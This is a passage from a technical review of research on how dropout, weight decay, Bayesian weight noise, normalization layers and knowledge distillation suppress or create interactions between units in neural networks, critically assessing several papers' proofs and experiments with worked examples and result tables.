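Suppose that a pair of units has a joint effect of 1 on its own, and that each of four context units reduces it by 0.25. With all four present, the joint effect is 1 + 4 × (−0.25) = 0. If dropout leaves two of them, it is 1 + 2 × (−0.25) = 0.5, so dropout has created an interaction where the full network had none. The pairwise Shapley interaction, which averages over context orders, also rises, from 0.5 with four context units to 0.75 with two. At a dropout rate of 0.5, both members of the pair survive only a quarter of the time, but even counting the steps in which either is removed, the average joint effect is 0.125, which is still more than zero.

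Zhang and colleagues rule such cases out by assuming that most components share a sign. This assumption is restrictive, because components of opposite sign appear whenever pieces of evidence are redundant. Under the earlier rule that detects sky from any of ten blue patches, two blue patches interact only when the other eight are masked. Their interaction is −1 at context order 0 and zero at every other order, so their pairwise Shapley interaction is −1/9. If dropout leaves the pair and three more patches, the interaction becomes −1/4, more than twice as strong.

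One can check whether real networks satisfy the assumption, because the sum with $r$ survivors equals $I^{(r)}_{ij}$, the strength of the pair at context order $r$. Saying that dropout weakens a pair therefore amounts to saying that the pair is weaker in small contexts than in large ones. This would have to be true if all the components had the same sign, because each extra context unit could only increase the sum's magnitude.

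Zhang and colleagues measured interaction strength at different context orders in VGG-11 and VGG-19, image classifiers with 11 and 19 layers, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. In the final version of the paper, low context orders make up most of the interaction. This conflicts with the proof's assumption, because pairs that interact more strongly in small contexts get stronger when the context is thinned out. An earlier version of the paper reports that high context orders dominate, which would have fit the assumption. The measurement averages over many pairs, and some may still behave as assumed, but it is evidence against the assumption in the networks that the theory is meant to explain.

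Like the other derivations of dropout's effect, the proof treats the network as fixed, so the inequality doesn't establish that dropout weakens pairwise interactions in trained networks. It may well do so, but the evidence has to come from measurement.

### Which context orders dropout removes

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* reaches a stronger-sounding conclusion by a different route. Its derivation starts by writing the whole output as a constant, plus single effects, plus a weighted sum of pair strengths over all ordered pairs and all context orders. With $n$ inputs, the weight on context order $m$ is

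$$\frac{n-1-m}{n(n-1)}.$$

Averaging the output over every way of keeping exactly $k$ inputs changes the weight to

$$\frac{k-1-m}{n(n-1)}$$

for context orders up to $k-2$, and to zero above that. From this the paper concludes that dropout removes all high-order interactions and "slightly affects" low-order ones.

The first part follows. The second doesn't, as the weights for 100 inputs show when half of them survive (in units of 1/9,900):

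| Context order | Weight before | Weight after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 49 | 50 |
| 24 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 48 | 51 | 1 | 50 |
| 60 | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Dropout halves the weight of context order 0. High context orders lose a larger proportion of their weight, but they had little to begin with, so the low orders lose at least as much in absolute terms. Similarly, if a network computes only $3ab$, its average output falls from 3 to about 0.74, because both inputs survive together only a quarter of the time. The derivation therefore doesn't show that dropout leaves simple interactions nearly intact.

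The two derivations also describe different quantities. Zhang and colleagues describe how strong a pair is when both members survive. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation* describes how much each context order contributes to the average output, so it includes the steps in which dropout removes the pair itself. For this reason it needs no assumption about signs, but it also can't show whether any particular pair gets weaker.

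### The link to the Banzhaf value

Zhang and colleagues draw a second theoretical connection, to the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power that John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s. Like the Shapley value, it averages what a player adds to different groups of the other players, but it weights all groups equally. This is equivalent to including each of the other players independently with probability 0.5. Dropout selects the surviving units in the same way only when its rate is 0.5.

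For pairs, the corresponding Banzhaf interaction is the average joint effect over all contexts, and it too is a weighted sum of Harsanyi interactions:

$$I^{\text{Banzhaf}}_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{2^{|T|}}\, I(T \cup \{i,j\}).$$

The Shapley interaction weights each set by $1/(|T|+1)$, where $|T|$ is the number of units besides the pair. The Banzhaf interaction weights it by $1/2^{|T|}$, which is the survival rule at $p = 0.5$. Both weights are 1/2 when there is one unit besides the pair, but with eight, the Shapley weight is 1/9 and the Banzhaf weight is 1/256.

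Zhang and colleagues infer from the match in sampling that a network trained with dropout often sees the groups that matter for Banzhaf interactions and so learns stable, smooth values for them. This is a plausible argument that dropout helps the network learn interactions reliably, but not that it suppresses them. To connect the argument to Shapley interactions, which they use everywhere else, they show that Banzhaf and Shapley interactions change together during training.

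The theoretical link between dropout and the Shapley interaction is weaker than those curves suggest. With 100 other units, dropout at 0.5 keeps between 40 and 60 of them about 96% of the time, while the Shapley interaction gives those context orders only a fifth of its weight. Much of the Shapley interaction therefore comes from contexts that dropout at this rate hardly ever produces, including the low-order contexts that dominate in VGG networks.

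### Interactions in networks trained with dropout

The direct evidence for the first link is stronger than the proof. Zhang and colleagues trained AlexNet (an older image classifier) and three VGG networks on CIFAR-10 with and without dropout at a rate of 0.5, and found weaker pairwise interactions with dropout. They measured 80 pairs in each of ten images, estimating each interaction from 500 random samples. They then divided by the range of the network's scores so that larger outputs alone wouldn't make the interactions look stronger.

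For two of the networks they also varied the dropout rate. Interaction strength is in units of $10^{-7}$, and accuracy is on test images:

| Dropout rate | AlexNet interaction | AlexNet accuracy | VGG-11 interaction | VGG-11 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.73 | 66.2 | 9.26 | 61.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.90 | 67.1 | 9.21 | 61.7 |
| 0.3 | 8.77 | 66.6 | 9.15 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.39 | 67.5 | 8.01 | 60.9 |
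| 0.7 | 5.24 | 66.1 | 6.17 | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.93 | 57.0 | 2.69 | 28.5 |

In both networks, the interactions fall with every increase in the dropout rate. A rate of 0.5 removes 61% of the interaction in AlexNet but only 14% in VGG-11. The first two decreases in VGG-11 are too small to mean much, since repeated estimates of the same interactions could differ by nearly 10%, but the direction is clear at higher rates. These experiments apply dropout as people use it, to hidden units of real image classifiers. The experiments on pure noise by Lengerich and colleagues gave the weakest evidence for this case.

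The accuracy columns fit poorly with the second link, that weaker interactions make dropout useful. In AlexNet, interactions fall by three quarters as the dropout rate rises from 0 to 0.7, while accuracy stays within 1.5 points. In VGG-11, accuracy falls along with the interactions from the first increase in the dropout rate. If weaker interactions made dropout useful, VGG-11 should have gained accuracy at some dropout rate.

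### Stronger interactions on memorized images

To tie interactions to over-fitting, Zhang and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 5% of the training images in three datasets and trained networks until the training loss was almost zero. They counted the mislabeled images as over-fitted samples and compared interactions between patches of those images with interactions in correctly labeled ones:

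| Dataset | Network | Ordinary images | Over-fitted images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ResNet-44 | 0.00217 | 0.00364 | +68% |
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs) | ResNet-34 | 0.00257 | 0.00289 | +12% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | ResNet-34 | 0.00646 | 0.01170 | +81% |

All three differences have the expected sign, though the one for Tiny ImageNet is small and comes without an error estimate.

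The difference may be an artifact of scaling. In this experiment, but not the later ones, Zhang and colleagues normalized each image's interactions separately. For a classifier with many classes, they divided by the gap between the score of the labeled class and the average score of the other classes. A network that has barely memorized a wrong label probably has a narrow gap on that image, and dividing by a small number makes its interactions look strong. If the raw interactions on MNIST were equal, a gap 40% narrower on mislabeled images would produce the whole difference. Reporting the values before division would show whether scaling is responsible.

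Even without the artifact, the earlier doubt about cause remains. A network that labels one picture of a 3 as "8" but labels every similar picture correctly has to react to some combination of details that only this picture has. Blocking that combination might prevent memorization, or the network might memorize the label in another way. A more informative experiment would be to train on the same noisy labels with and without dropout, then check whether dropout reduces interactions mainly on the mislabeled images and whether the network then fails to learn the wrong labels.

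### The interaction loss

For their penalty, Zhang and colleagues add the average absolute strength of all pairs in one hidden layer to the ordinary training loss, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{Loss} = \text{Loss}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\big[\,|\bar I_{ij}|\,\big].$$

Computing this exactly would take far too long, so in practice they sample. At each step they pick two separate random groups of units, $A$ and $B$, each containing 5% of the layer. They then draw a random fraction between 0 and 1 and keep that fraction of the remaining units as a context $S$. Four passes through the upper layers give the joint effect of the two groups, and the penalty is its square:

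$$\big[v(S \cup A \cup B) - v(S \cup A) - v(S \cup B) + v(S)\big]^2.$$

The argument for replacing absolute values with squares assumes that a pair's joint effects across contexts follow a normal distribution and stay close to zero.

The replacement changes what the penalty discourages. Suppose $f = ab - 2abc$, with all inputs at 1. The pair $(a, b)$ has a joint effect of +1 without $c$ and −1 with it, so its pairwise Shapley interaction is zero, and so is the exact penalty. The sampled penalty is 1 in both contexts. It therefore discourages every departure from simple addition, including those that cancel in the average. If it reached zero, the score for each image would be a sum of separate contributions from the units of the layer where it is applied. This is a much stronger constraint than the name suggests, especially since Zhang and colleagues apply it at an early layer, with most of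 the network above it.

The penalty reduces interactions in VGG-11 from 9.26 to 0.08 at a weight of 50 and to 0.01 at a weight of 1,000, far below anything dropout achieves. But training VGG-11 took 29 minutes with the penalty, compared with 12 with dropout.

The penalty also falls when the network produces smaller scores. For AlexNet and the VGG networks, $v$ is the score before its conversion to a probability, and halving all the scores cuts the penalty to a quarter. Smaller scores don't explain the measured drop in interactions, because those measurements are normalized. But part of any gain in accuracy could come from discouraging overconfident scores.

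### Accuracy with dropout and with the penalty

Zhang and colleagues compared the penalty with dropout at 0.5, placed at the same layer, in eleven combinations of network and dataset. They trained on small subsets of the data (10% for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, 1% for CelebA), because networks trained on the full datasets showed little over-fitting. The last column here gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the four or five penalty weights they tried:

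| Dataset | Network | Neither | Dropout | Penalty, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 66.2 | 67.5 | 64.3 to 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 63.9 to 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-13 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 64.0 to 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 63.8 to 64.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 49.6 to 52.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 48.4 to 49.6 |
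| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16 | 33.4 | 36.8 | 38.0 to 42.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-19 | 37.6 | 32.6 | 38.2 to 45.2 |
| CelebA | VGG-13 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.7 to 94.9 |
| CelebA | VGG-16 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 93.8 to 94.6 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.9 to 93.1 |

Dropout raised accuracy in five settings, lowered it in five and made no difference in one. This is a poor result for a paper that sets out to explain why dropout works. Zhang and colleagues used small training sets to make over-fitting worse, so if dropout helps by suppressing the interactions behind over-fitting, it should have done well here. They attribute the drops in accuracy in the ResNets to a known conflict between dropout and batch normalization. That doesn't explain the three drops in VGG networks, one of which was five points.

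Some of these differences are noise. The accuracies on Tiny ImageNet are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 images. If so, dropout's gain of 0.4 in ResNet-34 amounts to two more images classified correctly. Each setting has one accuracy, with no indication of how much it varies between training runs. But noise is not a defense of the claim, because it would weaken the evidence from the gains as much as the evidence from the losses.

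Dropout's placement is part of the problem. It traditionally goes in the fully connected layers near the end of these networks, where every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. Moving it from AlexNet's third convolutional layer to the first fully connected one raised accuracy from 67.5 to 69.4, close to the 70.0 of the best penalty. In VGG-11, none of the alternative positions helped. When Zhang and colleagues moved both techniques to a fully connected layer in five of the settings, the penalty did better in three and dropout in two, and the penalty always did worse there than at the early layer. So the penalty's clear lead in the table holds for an early layer, where dropout isn't at its best.

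The penalty did much better than dropout. Of the 52 penalized networks in the table's ranges, 51 beat the corresponding network trained with neither technique, and the exception was AlexNet at the largest weight. Choosing the best weight afterwards exaggerates the gain, because Zhang and colleagues report test accuracy for every weight and mention no separate validation set. The figure of 66.3 for VGG-11, for instance, is the best of five. But a single weight of 200 for all four CIFAR-10 networks would still have gained between 2.7 and 5.1 points. The fixed dropout rate doesn't explain the gap between the penalty and dropout, at least in AlexNet and VGG-11, where no rate between 0.1 and 0.9 matched the best penalty.

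This counts as a successful prediction, but it is harder to say how much it confirms about interactions, because the paper compares the penalty only with dropout and with no treatment. Weight decay or early stopping might have produced similar gains on training sets this small. The penalty also constrains a deep network in many ways at once by pushing it towards simply adding up the separate effects of its inputs.

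The amount of suppression also doesn't reliably predict the amount of improvement. VGG-11 with dropout at 0.9 has an interaction strength of 2.69 and an accuracy of 28.5%, while a penalty weight of 50 brings the interaction down to 0.08 and the accuracy up to 63.9%. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in BERT, a language model they trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Dropout cut its interactions by a third and raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%. A penalty weight of 0.5 cut them by more than 99% and also raised accuracy to 77.1%.

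A defender could reply that dropout suppresses interactions, which helps, but also adds noise that interferes with learning, while the penalty provides the same benefit without the noise. The results are consistent with this. But predicting whether dropout will help then requires knowing how much harm the noise does, and the interaction account gives no way to estimate that. It also gives no way to choose the penalty weight in advance. The best weights ranged from 0.003 to 1,000, depending on the network and the dataset, and could be found only by trial.

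Zhang and colleagues presented the work as a poster at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, and there seems to be no published independent replication of the accuracy gains. A replication would take little compute, since training VGG-11 took 29 minutes on a single GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. To be useful, it would need to repeat each setting from several random starts, choose the penalty weight on validation images, and test as many values for weight decay as for the penalty.

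## Weight decay, early stopping, weight noise and batch normalization

Lengerich and colleagues also measured interactions under weight decay and early stopping, because if every technique that reduces over-fitting suppressed large interactions, the effect would explain little about dropout in particular. Weight decay keeps the weights small by adding the sum of their squares, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the training loss. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted its examples completely.

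### Weight decay

Lengerich and colleagues tested weight decay on the same pure-noise data they used for dropout. Strong weight decay suppressed large interactions only modestly. Matching dropout's effect would have required weight decay so strong that training became unstable, and above $\lambda = 0.2$ the networks learned constant functions.

The model with one weight per product suggests why. With inputs of −1 or +1, rescaled dropout at $p = 0.5$ reduces the coefficients 2, 3 and 4 of the running example to 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Weight decay instead minimizes $(\theta - w)^2 + \lambda w^2$ for each product with true coefficient $\theta$, so the network learns $w = \theta/(1+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$ the weights are 1, 1.5 and 2, half of each true coefficient regardless of how many inputs interact.

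Deep networks are more complicated, but shrinking all their weights together also shrinks all their interactions together. In a network with three hidden layers, no bias terms and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, halving every weight divides the output by sixteen and leaves the relative strengths of the interactions unchanged. This steep fall may be why the networks collapsed to constants.

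However, a constant output is correct when the data are pure noise. Lengerich and colleagues counted it as successful regularization when dropout pushed the variance of the output towards zero on these data, so the same outcome can't count against weight decay. A fairer comparison would add a real single-variable effect to the data, tune both techniques to remove the same amount of spurious three-way interaction, and check how much of the real effect each preserves.

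### Early stopping

For early stopping, Lengerich and colleagues kept the same kind of features, uniform between −1 and 1, but made the target depend on them. The three targets, before added noise, were $\sin(X_0)+\cos(X_1)$, $\sin(X_0)\cos(X_1)$ and $\sin(X_0)\cos(X_1)X_2$. They tracked one-way, two-way and three-way effects throughout training.

Networks with little dropout eventually over-fitted heavily through large interactions. Early stopping helped because networks tend to learn simple functions first, with or without dropout, although it did not target interactions directly. Dropout delayed the large interactions further, so stopping early prevented more of them.

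The one-weight-per-product model shows the same combination. Under masking without rescaling, each weight approaches its true value at a speed proportional to $(1-p)^k$. Suppose that training stops when a network without dropout has learned 86% of every coefficient:

| Size of interaction | No dropout, stopped early | Dropout at 0.5, stopped early | Dropout at 0.5, ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
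| 1 | 86% | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 39% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 22% | 92% |

In this model, early stopping alone affects interactions of all sizes equally, because the model leaves out the tendency to learn simple functions first. Early stopping combined with dropout suppresses the three-way term most, and longer training undoes nearly all of the suppression. In the actual experiment, networks with different dropout rates settled at different levels, which fits rescaled dropout better than plain masking.

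The test is weaker for genuine interactions, because the second and third targets consist mostly of lower-order effects. Lengerich and colleagues describe the second as containing only pairwise effects and the third only three-way effects. But between −1 and 1 the cosine only varies from 0.54 to 1, so multiplying by it changes little. Under functional ANOVA, about 97% of the variance of $\sin(X_0)\cos(X_1)$ comes from $X_0$ alone. About 97% of the variance of the third target comes from the pair $X_0$ and $X_2$, and under 3% from the three-way effect. The experiment therefore supports the claim that spurious large interactions appear late in training, but it can't establish how much dropout delays a real three-way interaction. Replacing $\cos(X_1)$ with $\sin(X_1)$ would fix this, since the sine averages zero over that range.

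### Random weights in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network replaces the single number for each weight with a probability distribution, usually a bell curve with a learned mean and variance. It averages the predictions of several networks drawn from those distributions. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2023) argues that such networks are less likely to learn large interactions. The claim covers networks whose weights vary independently, but not those that use dropout as their source of randomness.

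They first replace the noise in the weights with noise in the inputs and hidden units of an ordinary network, adjusting it layer by layer until the hidden units behave like those of the Bayesian network. The match is close for each unit separately, but the fit doesn't account for whether units vary together, which affects how noisy the interactions between them are.

Next, they show that noise disturbs large interactions more. If an interaction behaves like a product with strength $U$, each variable has noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the baseline lies a distance $\tau$ away, the variance of the interaction is

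$$U^2\big[(1+(\sigma/\tau)^2)^{|S|} - 1\big].$$

This is the variance formula for rescaled dropout, with $1+(\sigma/\tau)^2$ in place of $1/(1-p)$. Ren and colleagues tested input noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.5$, which is equivalent to dropout at a rate of about 1%. At that level, the growth they describe as exponential is nearly linear, from 0.010 for one variable to 0.127 for twelve. Yet the variance they measured did grow exponentially, so the formula can't fully explain it. Part of the growth could come from how noise accumulates in larger Harsanyi interactions.

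The last step is to show that a network learns noisy interactions less strongly. Ren and colleagues write the output for one input as a weighted sum of interactions, each switched on by a noisy value close to 1. When they fit the weights to a single target under squared error, each interaction's best weight is proportional to the mean of its noisy value divided by the variance, so larger interactions get smaller weights.

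A single target, though, does not determine the interactions. In the running example, the target is 9 when every input is 1. The weights 2, 3 and 4 add up to 9, but so do infinitely many other sets of weights, and even slight noise is enough to favor one of them. At the noise level of their test, the formula gives about 4.9, 2.4 and 1.6, which cuts the three-way term by 60%. A real dataset contains many combinations of inputs, which constrain each weight separately. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent coin flips of −1 or +1, the same relative noise gives 1.98, 2.94 and 3.88, so the three-way term loses only 3%.

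Ren and colleagues partly allow for this. They note that if the task requires large interactions, a Bayesian network has to reduce the variance of its weights, which it can do because it learns that variance. Dropout's rate, by contrast, is normally fixed. A more defensible claim is that weight noise favors small interactions when the training data can be fitted equally well with small or large ones.

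### The evidence from Bayesian networks

Ren and colleagues compared Bayesian and ordinary networks in three ways:

- They trained a Bayesian network, then fixed its weights at their means to make an ordinary one.
- They trained an ordinary network, then added noise to its weights to make a Bayesian one.
- They trained one of each separately until both had the same training accuracy.

Large interactions were weaker in the Bayesian network in every comparison. The first two comparisons covered LeNet, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and simpler networks on handwritten digits, census records and television news. Neither tests the effect of training, because both networks in each pair have the same learned mean weights. The difference comes from random weights and from averaging the predictions of ten sampled networks. Averaging weakens interactions that the ten networks don't share. It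 also makes predictions less extreme, which changes the scale of the output.

Only one pair of networks, LeNet on CIFAR-10, was trained separately, so only that pair provides evidence about the effect of training. Even in that pair, the Bayesian network's output was an average over ten samples. Ren and colleagues could have separated the effect of training from that of averaging by fixing the trained Bayesian network's weights at their means and comparing it with the ordinary network. If its large interactions were still weaker, training with weight noise would be the likely cause.

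Ren and colleagues do not firmly claim that weaker large interactions improve performance, and they write that it is hard to say whether avoiding complex interactions is a drawback. Bayesian networks were slightly more accurate than their fixed-weight versions under adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input chosen to cause errors. Their accuracy was 77.5% against 75.2% on census records and 53.5% against 50.5% on television news. The difference may have little to do with interactions, because such attacks use the network's gradients and random weights make those gradients noisy.

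### What batch normalization could do to interactions

No one seems to have published a measurement of how batch normalization affects the size or context order of interactions. Zhang and colleagues measured interactions in ResNets, which use batch normalization, and in networks without it. But they scored the ResNets on output probabilities and the other networks on outputs before conversion to probabilities, so the values are not comparable. Measuring the effect directly would require training one architecture with and without batch normalization and scoring both versions in the same way.

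After rescaling a unit with its batch statistics, batch normalization applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. At test time it replaces the batch statistics with a fixed mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ accumulated during training, so it turns a value $x$ into

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-m}{s}+\beta.$$

This only multiplies $x$ by one constant and adds another. For example, if a unit computes $2a + 3b$, with $m = 1$, $s = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the result is $a + 1.5b - 0.5$. A unit without normalization can compute the same thing with weights of 1 and 1.5 and a bias of −0.5. Batch normalization itself therefore adds no interaction at test time, and any effect on interactions must come through the weights that the network learned with it.

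One way batch normalization could affect interactions is by adding noise. During training, each image's activations depend on the other images in its batch (*Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure*, 2018). In *Batch Normalization Explained*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022) describe the resulting variation as a dropout-like perturbation that reduces over-fitting. If this noise disrupts larger products of units more, as dropout does, batch normalization should suppress large interactions.

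The effect is probably small for ordinary batches. For roughly normal activations in a fully connected layer, errors in the batch mean and standard deviation disturb a typical activation with a relative variance of about $1.5/m_B$, where $m_B$ is the number of images in the batch. This is 1.2% for 128 images, similar to dropout at a rate of about 1%, and roughly 19% for eight images, similar to dropout at a rate of 16%. The interaction account therefore predicts fewer large interactions when the statistics come from fewer images. An experiment could test this by changing only the number of images used for the statistics, not the number used for each weight update.

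Batch normalization could also have the opposite effect. *Is Batch Norm unique?* (2020) reports that in untrained networks, batch normalization makes slightly different versions of the same input less alike as they pass through the layers, mainly because it subtracts the batch mean. A network that reacts so strongly to small differences may start training with more large interactions. The two effects could offset each other, so theory alone is not enough to predict even whether batch normalization increases or reduces large interactions overall.

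### Layer normalization creates interactions itself

*Machine Learning* (2025) describes layer normalization as a variant that calculates its statistics within a single example instead of across a batch. The divisor therefore changes with the input in both training and testing, which is enough to create interactions.

Consider a layer of four units with the values $a$, $-a$, $b$ and $-b$. No unit depends on more than one input. The mean is zero and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$, so layer normalization changes the first unit to

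$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}}.$$

With both inputs at 1, the result is 1. Masking $b$ with zero raises it to 1.41, and masking $a$ lowers it to 0. The Harsanyi interaction of the pair is therefore 1 − 1.41 − 0 = −0.41, although nothing in the layer combined $a$ and $b$ before normalization. (When both are masked, the small constant that implementations add to the divisor keeps the output at zero.)

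With more inputs, the divisor contains all of them, and interactions of every size can appear. Measurements in networks with layer normalization, which include most language models, therefore mix interactions from the divisor with those from the learned weights. Training may strengthen or cancel the divisor's interactions, so the example doesn't establish that layer normalization increases large interactions overall.

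### Why dropout and batch normalization conflict

Zhang and colleagues blamed dropout's poor results in ResNets on a conflict with batch normalization. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, explain this conflict without using interactions. Rescaled dropout preserves the average of an activation but not its variance. For an activation with mean $c$ and variance $v$, the variance during training at dropout rate $p$ is

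$$\frac{c^2+v}{1-p}-c^2.$$

At test time dropout is off and the variance returns to $v$, but batch normalization still uses the variance it stored during training. If the mean is zero and $p = 0.5$, the stored variance is twice the test-time variance, so batch normalization divides by too large a number and its output has a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1. Later layers then receive inputs on a different scale than in training, and the errors can grow with depth.

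The mismatch is smaller when a wide layer of weights lies between dropout and batch normalization, because each unit then sums many inputs and much of the dropout noise averages out. Li and colleagues measured this effect by dividing the square of the sum of a unit's weights by the sum of their squares. On CIFAR-10 this ratio averaged 2.9 in a narrow ResNet and 52.7 in a wide one. For inputs with mean zero and pairwise correlation 0.5, their formula at $p = 0.5$ gives a test variance of 66% of the stored value in the narrow network and 96% in the wide one. This would explain why dropout can help wide ResNets but harms narrow ones.

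To test the explanation, Li and colleagues trained networks with dropout at 0.5 directly before batch normalization layers. They then passed the training images through again with dropout off and updated only the stored means and variances. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*, had proposed a similar correction. The test errors on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, were, in percent:

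| Network | No dropout | Dropout | Dropout, statistics updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet | 23.73 | 32.45 | 26.57 |
| ResNeXt | 17.78 | 19.04 | 18.24 |
| Wide ResNet | 19.17 | 21.08 | 20.70 |
| DenseNet | 22.58 | 31.45 | 26.98 |

In PreResNet, the update removed 5.9 of the 8.7 points of error that dropout had added, without changing any weights. Dropout's effect on the weights, and so on the interactions they produce, therefore can't explain this part of the added error. But the update removed only half of the added error in DenseNet and a fifth in Wide ResNet. With dropout in a more common position, before the last convolution of each block, it removed 0.3 of 1.8 points in PreResNet. Variance shift thus explains much of the added error in some networks and little in others. The rest could come from dropout's noise, or from suppressing interactions that the network needed.

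Li and colleagues also avoided the mismatch by applying dropout only once, after the last batch normalization layer. This removed most of the harm, but the benefit was small. On CIFAR-100, the best of four dropout rates lowered the error by 0.7 points in DenseNet, by 0.3 in PreResNet and by almost nothing in the other two networks.

Unlike the interaction account, variance shift predicts that dropout will do damage at high rates, in narrow layers and shortly before batch normalization. It also complicates the comparison between dropout and the interaction penalty in ResNets. Zhang and colleagues calculated the penalty in a separate pass that left the batch normalization values unchanged, so the mismatch affected only dropout. Updating the stored statistics of their dropout-trained ResNets would remove this disadvantage and take only one more pass through the training images.

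## Knowledge distillation as the removal of complex interactions

Distillation replaces the training targets, unlike dropout, weight decay and batch normalization. A language model trained on ordinary text has one correct target at each step, the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. In distillation, the target is a teacher model's probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the student model can also learn that "novice" would have been nearly as good as "beginner". Students often outperform equally small models trained on text alone, but researchers disagree about why.

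The Shanghai group first explained distillation using "knowledge points" rather than interactions. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (Cheng, Rao and colleagues, 2020) counted these points, which are roughly the parts of an input whose information a network keeps. A later version, *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022), mainly covers students that copy a teacher's intermediate layers, and argues that copying forces them to mimic the teacher's knowledge points. But each knowledge point belongs to a single piece of the input, so counting them can't show whether the student combines pieces in the same way as the teacher.

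Wang and colleagues studied the same question in language models. They argue that distillation makes interactions sparser mainly by suppressing "complex" ones, which involve many words. The student supposedly keeps the teacher's strongest interactions and discards the rest as noise.

### Six distillation methods

The study compares six methods, which differ in the text the student trains on and in what it has to match:

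| Method | Training text | What the student matches |
|---|---|---|
| KD (the standard method) | Fixed dataset | Teacher's probabilities |
| SeqKD | Teacher's own answers | The text itself |
| ImitKD | Student's own answers | Teacher's probabilities |
| MiniLLM | Student's own answers | Teacher's probabilities, with more weight on avoiding text the teacher finds unlikely |
| GKD | Fixed data and student's answers | Teacher's probabilities, with a compromise between the KD and MiniLLM measures |
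| DISTILLM | Fixed data and selected student answers | Teacher's probabilities, with a more stable measure |

Wang and colleagues applied all six methods to seven students from three families of language models. They distilled a GPT-2 teacher with 1.5 billion parameters into students with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 billion, OPT-13B into students with 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion, and LLaMA-13B into LLaMA-7B. They compared the distilled students with the same models before any further training (the base models) and after supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on example answers.

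All the training used databricks-dolly-15k, a collection of instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. The main performance measure was ROUGE-L, which scores how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order.

To measure interactions, Wang and colleagues masked words in the instruction and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The output $v$ is the log-odds of the geometric mean of the student's probabilities for the tokens of the reference answer. Using the geometric mean keeps long answers from scoring lower just for being long. They report using 13 words per input, which gives $2^{13}-1 = 8{,}191$ Harsanyi interactions.

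### Measuring sparsity

Wang and colleagues measure sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, and with Shannon entropy. If $u_1 \le u_2 \le \dots \le u_M$ are the absolute strengths of the $M$ interactions in increasing order, the Gini coefficient is

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{M} i\,u_i}{M\sum_{i=1}^{M} u_i} - \frac{M+1}{M}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all interactions are equally strong and close to 1 when one dominates. The entropy is $H = -\sum_S p_S \log p_S$, where $p_S$ is the share of the total strength that belongs to the set $S$. Sparser interactions have a higher Gini coefficient and a lower entropy.

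Both measures depend only on relative strength, which creates a problem for any claim about removal. The running example, with seven possible interactions, shows this:

| Function | Gini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| $2a + 3ab + 4abc$ | 0.63 | 1.06 |
| $2a + 3ab$ | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| $2a + 3ab + 40abc$ | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Deleting the three-way interaction makes the function sparser, which fits the account of distillation, but making that interaction ten times stronger makes the function sparser still without removing anything. A student could therefore score as sparser because a few of its interactions grew. The plots that show most interactions of distilled students near zero are ambiguous in the same way, because Wang and colleagues first divide by the strongest interaction in each input. Comparing the average strength of complex interactions before and after distillation, without this division,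 would show whether distillation removes anything.

### Interactions before and after distillation

Distilled students had higher Gini coefficients and lower entropy than both the base models and the fine-tuned students. Wang and colleagues then separated simple interactions from complex ones, which they define as involving at least a third of the words (five or more out of 13). The Gini coefficient rose clearly among the complex interactions, but rose less or fell among the simple ones. Moving the boundary to a fifth or half of the words gave the same pattern.

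These are the Gini coefficients of complex interactions in the distilled GPT-2 students:

| Student | KD | SeqKD | ImitKD | MiniLLM | GKD | DISTILLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-0.1B | 0.523 | 0.568 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.539 | 0.550 |
| GPT-2-0.3B | 0.552 | 0.577 | 0.541 | 0.580 | 0.566 | 0.613 |
| GPT-2-0.7B | 0.568 | 0.565 | 0.477 | 0.569 | 0.510 | 0.576 |

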